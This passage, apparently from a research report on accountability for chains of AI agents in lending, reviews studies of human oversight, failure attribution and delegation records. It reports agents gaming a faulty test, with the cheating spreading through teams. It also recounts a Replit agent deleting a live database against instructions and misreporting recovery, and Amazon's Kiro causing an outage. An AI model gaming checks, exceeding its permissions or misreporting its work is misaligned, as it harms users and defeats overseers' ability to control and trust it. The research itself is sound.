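In all these cases a person or company had chosen the supplier or software, or had at least been able to object. TSB's contracts identified the 85 suppliers, and employers subscribed to Workday. If an agent at G picked K while an application was pending, the PRA's reasoning would still apply to a manager who had let it do so. But the regulator would have no equivalent of the October 2017 warning, since nobody would have reported on K. It would have to show that a reasonable manager would have restricted the agent's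 choice beforehand, and the TSB decision contains little guidance on that point.

The reasoning in *Mobley* would be harder to apply to K. G's estimate helps to decide who gets a loan, so G resembles Workday, but K only labels transactions and may not know what the labels are for. K's work is closer to the rote work that Judge Lin contrasted with Workday's role. Her hypothetical also assumed that the vendor knew what its tool was doing. If nobody at F, G or K knows that a sub-agent treats some applicants differently, classifying K as an agent in law would not establish intent, and the applicants would have to rely on claims that do not require it.

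The evidence would be harder to obtain too. Moffatt had a screenshot, Knight held its own emails and code, and the PRA could examine a regulated bank that had the supplier's letter on file. In the worked chain, only K might hold the crucial record, and K may not answer to F's regulator.

Published cases are also skewed towards failures that somebody noticed. Moffatt had two contradictory statements from the same website, TSB's customers could not use their accounts, and Knight lost a large sum in one morning. An applicant whose salary K's sub-agent misfiled would receive an ordinary refusal and might try another bank without learning of the error.

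## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

An applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake depends on someone at the bank to notice it. Several of the legal definitions assume that a person could notice such mistakes, including those of the human who intervenes under the GDPR, the overseer under the EU AI Act and the quality unit that clears an agent's output. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors in a machine's work and counting how many of the errors people find. Many of the experiments look for automation bias, the term the AI Act uses for over-reliance on machines.

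### People who supervise AI agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), even though the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

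In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but misread it.

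Participants were also usually confident when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 such cases. A reviewer's sincere assurance that the work is correct, like the one TSB's chief information officer gave his board, is therefore weak evidence that it is.

People also struggle to check an agent's finished work. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. They spent nearly four minutes on each answer. They judged 73% correctly with the agent's ordinary record of its steps, and 77% with a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and linked each one to evidence. The published averages imply that reviewers accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. But those who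 accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the redesigned display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to be careful with tidy summaries of what a chain of agents did.

Approving each action in advance works somewhat better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that took about 11 minutes including questionnaires. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching ones. They approved the rest, and a log would have recorded those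 approvals as if they were proper oversight.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Knowing the subject may not be enough to catch an AI system's errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI system's output. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received correct advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may reflect the loss of useful help rather than harm from the errors.

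Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by having 46 dermatology physicians each answer alone first. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones.

When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for doctors who thought at least one source did. This does not prove that the citations changed their minds, because doctors who already doubted themselves may have read the sources more generously. Still, a bank that asks G to attach K's categories to its estimate should expect some reviewers to find the estimate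 more convincing because of them, even if the categories are wrong.

Some professionals are good at rejecting bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers classed only 12 readings as harm from adopting its error. The pathologists could presumably reject the other errors because they could examine the tissue themselves, whereas a loan reviewer who sees only G's estimate has no comparable evidence to check.

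*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

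### Reviewers who reject good advice

A reviewer can also make a correct decision worse. The European Commission's research centre tested this in a 2023 experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

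Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The professionals slightly favoured women when they worked without AI, but discriminated against women when they used the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, partly because reviewers overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, 13 of them said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

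In the case of the refused loan, a human reviewer might therefore let K's mistake through in one file and turn down a deserving applicant in the next. But human review can reduce bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), shortlists that an AI recommended to recruiters scored 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, and the recruiters' selections from those lists scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without AI scored 0.813.

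### Whether explanations, training or time help

Explanations only sometimes help reviewers catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation helps most when the reviewer can check it against independent information, as the refused applicant could with their own salary.

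General training in AI seems less useful than knowledge of the work itself. The physicians in Pakistan had completed their AI course and still followed wrong advice. Among the programmers, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediates 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. A small simulation in breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more radiology training had a strong protective effect. A bank choosing an overseer under the AI Act should probably prefer an experienced loan officer to someone who has only taken a course on AI.

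Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have led the others to fix it. Feedback may matter more. After participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

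Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT's advice either alone or with its general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different AI models. Together, the additions raised scores by 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be quite small. A bank could similarly have a second tool sort the same transactions and flag any file where its result differs from K's.

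### What an overseer needs, and how many a bank would need

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier research. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the organisation should train overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and should not penalise them for overriding the system when this slows down the work.

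A chain of delegation mainly undermines the second condition. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the relevant event happened earlier, in a delegated sub-task, and that another company may control the logs.

The bank would need about 21 people working eight-hour days to review every step its agents take, assuming it decides 500 loan files a day, the agents take 40 steps on each, and each step takes 30 seconds to review. That is 20,000 steps and about 167 hours of review a day. Reviewing only the final outcomes, at two minutes each, would take about 17 hours a day. The table also includes estimates based on how fast people worked in two of the experiments, though their tasks were not lending decisions.

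| What staff review | Time for each | Hours a day | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 steps | 30 seconds (assumption) | 167 | 21 |
| All 20,000 steps | 8 seconds, as in Yan | 44 | 6 |
| 500 outcomes | 2 minutes (assumption) | 17 | Just over 2 |
| 500 outcomes | Just under 4 minutes, as in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | 32 | 4 |

People who worked at the speeds recorded in the experiments let through 40% or more of the errors. Reviewers may also get worse as the day goes on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, possibly long before any failure becomes visible. Some steps would be hard to judge even for an alert reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the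 approval request showed a command but not what it would do.

Reviewing only outcomes is feasible, but reviewers would miss the error in the example chain, because the refusal follows correctly from G's low estimate. They would also miss harm that doesn't change the outcome. For example, the loan decision could be correct even if G's agent sent the bank statements to a company that had no right to them. If several reviewers split the 500 files, none of them may notice that customers who work for the same employer keep being refused.

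### What this says about legal oversight

In most of these experiments, one person reviews one recommendation or one finished piece of work. They do not reproduce a chain in which G's agent has already built K's error into an estimate and the reviewer works for a third company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research more broadly for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. It is hard to predict whether staff at a working bank would do better or worse than the participants in these experiments. They would have more at stake than the programmer who told Dissanayake's team that the tasks "felt low stakes". But errors would be much rarer than in a trial where half the advice is wrong, and people who seldom find an error tend to stop looking.

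The law does not set a detection rate either. The AI Act requires companies to make oversight possible and assign capable people to it, so one missed error does not prove a breach. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies another obstacle in that nobody may know the correct outcome. An overseer in hiring has to consider discrimination law as well as the provider's statistical measure of fairness, so it is hard to tell whether the AI unduly influenced their judgement. The misfiled salary is an easier case because the bank statement shows the right answer.

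The experiments are more useful as evidence of what a company should have expected. In 2022, the American researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green wanted agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. The newer studies strengthen this argument. A senior manager at a British bank who must show that they took reasonable steps could hardly rely on a reviewer's approval alone, unless the bank had tested its reviewers with planted errors and knew how many they caught.

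### Limits, samples and stop rules

A bank could reply that people can oversee an agent without reading files, by deciding what it may do, which cases staff recheck and what makes the system halt. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system, based on the experiment with bankers and recruiters.

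Companies already build limits into agents. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm actions with real consequences, required them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. In Yan's experiment, firm limits worked, but people were reluctant to set them. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action individually, although Yan did not assign all of the group's members at random. A bank that restricts its orchestrator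 to a fixed list of suppliers has in effect set a "never" rule for K that a tired reviewer cannot waive.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that if every request tires the reviewer, safety peaks when they review only some of the actions. Choosing which actions to review is difficult, since reviewers in the same paper agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky.

Random samples avoid that choice, but they still depend on the person who checks them. In the earlier example, K's sub-agent misfiled 200 salaries, and bank staff who reopened one refusal in fifty had a 98% chance of examining at least one affected file. If they recognised the error in only 39% of the affected files they opened, as the programmers did with silent defects, the chance of discovering it would be about 79%. At 8%, the rate for the hardest programming task, it would be about 27%. Sampling therefore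 works well for a repeated error that staff can recognise, and the bank could test whether they do by planting a few misfiled salaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less over time, which can be a sign of fatigue rather than a better agent.

The best support for stop rules comes from the coding experiment, where participants readily recognised faulty code once a check had visibly failed. Holding a file whenever the stated salary and K's categories disagree would give bank staff a similar alarm. It would be a mistake to use such alarms just to keep staff alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. (Only six people were in the second group, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.)

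An alarm also has to come before the action. In the incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies, any chance to intervene while an agent was working had passed before anyone could use it. For the changed dose, this favours a maximum dose that the pump enforces over an alert that reaches a nurse a minute later.

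## Experiments on tracing an error through several agents

If nobody stops an error in time, someone has to trace its source. A law can name the bank's head of retail lending or a device maker's person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC), but this helps little if nobody can connect the faulty act to them. Researchers call the search for that act failure attribution. They give a person or an AI model the log of a failed run and ask which agent caused the failure, and at which step.

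### The Who&When dataset

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a dataset that researchers from Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and other institutions released in 2025. It contains logs of 184 failed runs in which AI agents worked together on a task. The logs average 9 steps in the part of the dataset where software assembled the team of agents, and 29 steps in the part where people designed it. For each run, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

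In the original tests, AI models read the logs and tried to give the same answers. The best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The agent is easier to identify because a log contains fewer agents than steps. Knowing the agent may be enough to settle who pays, since an agent can usually be traced to a company. To show that somebody should have intervened, an investigator also needs to know the step, because it shows when the mistake happened and what anyone could have known by then.

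### The best results of 2026

Newer models find the decisive step much more often. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, on Who&When logs. The best of them found 52% of the decisive steps in short logs and 39% in long ones. The published percentages imply that the test used only 28 long logs, so one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. The study also found that small open models contain information about the decisive step that is missing from their answers. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of one Qwen model found 47.6% of the decisive steps in short logs, while the model's own answers identified at most 14.3%.

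*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on how agents use the information they receive. Its method estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then checks the most important hand-overs to see whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, repeated an existing error or introduced a new one. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. K's sub-agent made the same kind of mistake when it read an impurity of 0.31% as 0.031%. An investigator who traced the figure back to the laboratory report would miss the error unless they also compared the two numbers.

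*ASCon* (2026) reports higher scores for a model trained for the task. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an investigating agent on more detailed logs. The four sets of results come from different logs and conditions, so they do not form a ranking.

| Source | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Five commercial models, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
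| Zheng and colleagues | The same models, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Guo and colleagues | Average over five sets of logs | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| *ASCon* | A specially trained model on its main benchmark | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | An investigating agent with complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |

BLADE's average combines very different results. Three of its five sets come from *Who&When Pro*, a newer dataset of 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's creators inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. BLADE found 80.9% of the errors inserted into runs by a team of agents called Magentic-One, but only 31.0% of the decisive steps in Who&When logs from the same team. Run length explains part of the gap, since accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% when the agents had taken more than seven steps. Inserted errors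 may also be easier to spot than those an agent makes by itself. The 31.0% figure is probably the safer guide for a real investigation.

### What the log has to contain

Who&When logs include what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues concluded that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the dataset's cases. They therefore collected 220 failed runs with complete logs, including each agent's instructions, inputs and tool calls. When they removed the inputs and the background information about the system, their investigating agent's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent responsible and from 30% to 17% at identifying the faulty step. F would also be missing inputs, because A2A gives it G's estimate but not what K's sub-agent received.

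Even experts with complete logs did not always agree at first. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to a later agent if that agent had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If G's sub-agent was supposed to verify K's categories, the refused loan would be G's fault under this rule but K's under the original Who&When rule. No log can show which rule is right, because that depends on what G had agreed or was legally required to check.

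*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid explanations, and that models score poorly partly because benchmarks accept only one. Courts have less trouble with this because they can hold several parties liable for the same loss. *POIROT* (2026) allows for several faults at once in its tests on a clinical rehabilitation system and a trading system. An answer counts as correct only if it identifies every faulty agent and no others.

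A finished log also cannot show that one event caused another, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They propose restoring the system to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause, and letting the system continue. For the refused loan, an investigator would replace "one-off transfer" with "salary" and let G's sub-agent and the orchestrator finish. If the orchestrator then granted the loan, the wrong label had caused the refusal.

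Restoring the earlier state is hard. In one of their tests, copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases when simulated tools failed occasionally and in 20 when they failed more often. The snapshots had left out the position in a sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved it, every copy matched the original. The final outcome never changed in these tests, so comparing outcomes alone would not have exposed the problem. If G or K had updated its agent since the refusal, a rerun would test a different system.

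### When the fault began elsewhere

These methods look for a faulty step inside one run. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to look beyond that run. In its 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems that contained a faulty test. Correct code always failed this test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the test. Agents that cheated wrote code just to pass it, which the instructions prohibited.

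Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

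Some agents cheated before they had seen any other agent do it. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

The fault may therefore not have begun with the agent that acted wrongly. Suppose G runs many agents that share a record of finished estimates. One of them skips the bank statement and enters a default income, and G's automatic check accepts the estimate because the format is right. Other agents copy the method. An investigator who reads the log of the refused loan can correctly identify the agent that handled this applicant, but that log doesn't include the other customer's file, where the practice started. The practice also originated with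 whoever at G decided what the check would accept. To find that person, the investigator would need the shared record and earlier versions of the instructions. Tracing the practice this way could lead more directly to an accountable human than examining the faulty step.

The results may not carry over to lending. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most of the agents used the same OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. K's misfiled salary is also an honest mistake, and the study does not show that honest mistakes spread the same way.

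### How a delegation record works

A delegation record shows on whose authority an agent acted. It gives each agent a verifiable identity and starts from a grant of authority that a human has signed. Each hand-over passes on the same permissions or fewer, and a log links the steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) warns that even a perfect log does not limit access, because every agent could still pass on all the access it had received. Two permissions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential documents and sending email, can also be dangerous together.

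Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes an Agent Identity Protocol that works with A2A and with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools. For the refused loan, it would work as follows:

1. The bank's employee signs a first block of data. It states what the orchestrator may do, how much it may spend, how many times agents may pass the task on, and when the authority expires.
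2. The orchestrator adds a block for G's sub-agent and signs it with its own key. The block names both agents, limits G's access to one applicant's statements and states the purpose of the task.
3. G's sub-agent adds a similar block for K's. If it tries to grant wider access than it received, or if the bank has not allowed a second hand-over, verification fails.
4. K's sub-agent can add a final block with the cost, whether anyone verified the result, and a hash, which is a short code that would no longer match if someone altered the result.

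In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks. It added 2.35 milliseconds to a working system of several agents, less than 0.1% of the total time. Prakash also cites a scan of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which checked who was calling them. But *InterSAGE* (2026) points out that the protocol would not catch an operator who widens an agent's capabilities. The final block is also optional, and a system can sign the first block in place of a human, so a valid record might not include a natural person.

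*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about the starting point, tracing every hand-over back to a human's authorisation. The draft extends OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to accounts. The server that issues the permission signs a record of each hand-over. The delegating agent can sign too, so that neither can invent or deny the hand-over alone. The server can also stop and ask the user for approval, for example when an agent delegates to a new agent or to another organisation. The bank's employee could then have learned of K before K received any data. The draft is a proposal by individuals, not an adopted standard, and expires on 8 December 2026.

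### Authorised but wrong

A valid record proves that the employee authorised the work and that G passed part of it to K, but not that K sorted the transactions correctly. Conversely, if G called K without permission and K returned the right label, G would have exceeded its authority without causing the refusal.

| Evidence about the refused loan | What it can prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
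| Delegation record | The employee authorised the task and G passed part of it to K | Whether K's label was right |
| Complete log | K received a salary payment and labelled it a one-off transfer | Whether the label changed the decision |
| Rerun with the correct label | The orchestrator would have granted the loan | Who should have caught the mistake |

Part 11 audit trails and the logs that the AI Act requires can supply parts of the complete log, but only for the records and systems those rules cover. Jenkins and colleagues add that a trace must show who controlled each part of the work and when someone could have intervened. They also describe a conflict with privacy, since a log detailed enough to reveal K's mistake would contain the applicant's bank transactions. They suggest layered records, with access based on a person's role. A hash reveals much less, but it can't be used to find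 the mistake unless somebody has kept the result it was computed from.

### The chance of a complete record

The worked chain has three hand-overs: from the employee to the orchestrator, from the orchestrator to G, and from G to K. Suppose the companies record each hand-over correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of a complete record after n hand-overs is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 86% for three and 60% for ten. For a 99% chance of a complete record after ten hand-overs, the companies would have to record each one correctly about 99.9% of the time.

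An investigator must also interpret the record correctly. BLADE found the decisive step in 54% of the short Who&When logs. A tool that did as well on complete records but always failed on incomplete ones would find the step in about 46% of cases with three hand-overs.

The assumption of independence is unlikely to hold exactly, because agents at one company often share logging software and a single outage can erase several records. If each hand-over still has a 95% chance of having a record, the chance of a complete record for a chain of ten hand-overs lies between 50%, if failures never coincide, and 95%, if they always do. For three hand-overs, the lower limit is 85%, while the upper limit is 95% whatever the chain's length. Failures that coincide leave more chains with complete records, but one outage could remove the evidence for a whole day's loan decisions.

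The companies are also unlikely to be equally reliable, since F and G have legal reasons to keep records and K may not. If the first two hand-overs each have a 99% chance of a correct record and the one to K has a 70% chance, the chance of a complete record falls to about 69%. It could be lower when there is an error to trace, because whatever confused K's sub-agent may also have disrupted its log, and K may have deleted the log by the time the applicant complains.

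## Deployed agents: field studies and surveys on who is in charge

A complete record of the refused loan would show whether anyone at the bank had approved a step or stopped an agent. AI developers hold records like this for very large numbers of users, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published statistics from theirs. Other evidence comes from surveys in which firms say who is accountable for their AI. The usage data come mostly from programmers, while the best surveys cover British financial firms, so the two kinds of evidence rarely describe the same people.

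### How closely people watch their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

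By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Oversight of this kind is hard to prove later, because a user who watches and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching.

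*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions by researchers outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, a rate similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic presents the agent's stops to ask for clarification as an important form of oversight, but the agent stopped much less often in these sessions than Anthropic had reported. Users were hardly passive, since they objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of their prompts.

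Users did not catch every problem. When they left all the coding to the agent, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote the code alone. Users objected about equally often however much of the code the agent wrote. They probably objected to faults they could see, such as a button that did not work, and security weaknesses usually aren't visible.

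Some people run more agents than they can watch. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Someone who spent an eight-hour day watching one agent at a time would see at most 11% of this work. The 71 hours include pauses of up to 30 minutes. Outside customers use Codex much less intensively, so this level of use is possible but not typical.

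Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. How much freedom they gave an agent depended much more on the developer than on the type of work, so the study recommends that teams agree on permissions. Without such an agreement, a bank might have one employee who checks every step an agent takes and another who checks none, while its policy describes both agents as supervised.

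Anthropic's data on customers' own agents cover more kinds of work but are harder to interpret. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes identified a human who was not there, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper limit. Anthropic also cannot see whether customers review the results later in their own systems. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and finance accounted for no more than a few percent.

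Anthropic uses these results to argue that rules should not require a human to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Yan's experiment with hurried approvals supports it.

### Delegation that nobody counts

None of these figures shows how often one agent delegates to another, let alone to another company's agent. Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it sees individual actions but not the sequence they belong to. If F's orchestrator used a model from one developer and K's sub-agent used a model from another, each developer would see only its own part of the chain. The 71 hours of Codex work don't show delegation between agents either, because one person can start several agents that never exchange a message.

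*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities, is the best public overview of the agents. It compares 30 leading products as they stood at the end of 2025 and rates their autonomy from L1 to L5, a scale much like the five human roles that Mills describes. Agents that operate a web browser work at L4 or L5, and their users have little opportunity to intervene during a task. According to the AI Agent Index website, agents for businesses are at L1 or L2 while someone designs them but reach L3 to L5 once deployed. The employee who sets up such an agent can therefore have much more control over it than the colleague who is in charge when it runs.

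The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent. The researchers used public information, so other developers may give such documents to customers privately. They invited the companies to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by the time of publication. A bank comparing suppliers before buying an orchestrator would find a lot of public information about features but rather little about how the agent behaves when something goes wrong.

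### Two agents that went too far

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

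Amazon responded differently to an incident in its cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service for tracking cloud costs had failed for 13 hours in one region the previous December, after Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon attributed the outage to user error rather than the AI, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It then required a second person's review for access to live systems.

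Replit accepted responsibility as the maker of a product that should have prevented the deletion, whatever the user had allowed. Amazon, which both makes and uses Kiro, blamed the access permissions it had given an employee. Under the EU AI Act's categories, Replit reasoned like a provider and Amazon like a deployer. Neither statement was a legal finding, and companies word such statements with their customers in mind. These cases were also easy because each involved one agent and one company's product, the damage was obvious within hours, and everyone knew who had given the agent its task.

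### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. They gave the firms a list of 16 governance measures and asked which they used specifically for AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 84% of the firms using AI selected an "accountable person or persons with responsibility for the AI framework", the most common answer. A framework is a set of internal rules, so a firm could truthfully select this answer even if it had never decided who answers for an individual decision, such as a refusal.

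On a separate question about who was accountable for particular uses of AI and their outputs, 72% of firms using or planning to use AI named their executive leadership, 64% named developers and data scientists, and 57% named staff in the business area that used the system. Most firms reported at least three accountable persons or bodies. This fits the earlier suspicion that F would have too many candidates for the accountable manager. If the head of lending, the data team and the lending staff are all accountable for the orchestrator, each can reasonably assume that one of the others is checking it.

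Asked how well they understood the AI they used, 46% of firms chose "partial understanding" and 34% chose "complete understanding". Firms understood models from other companies less well than their own.

The successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full survey, including the detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents. Many used them only to support human decisions, but 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had some that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that could start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time.

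No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers. The refused loan in the worked chain is therefore still unusual in British finance. But other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Limited insight into external systems was an obstacle to using them for 34% of respondents.

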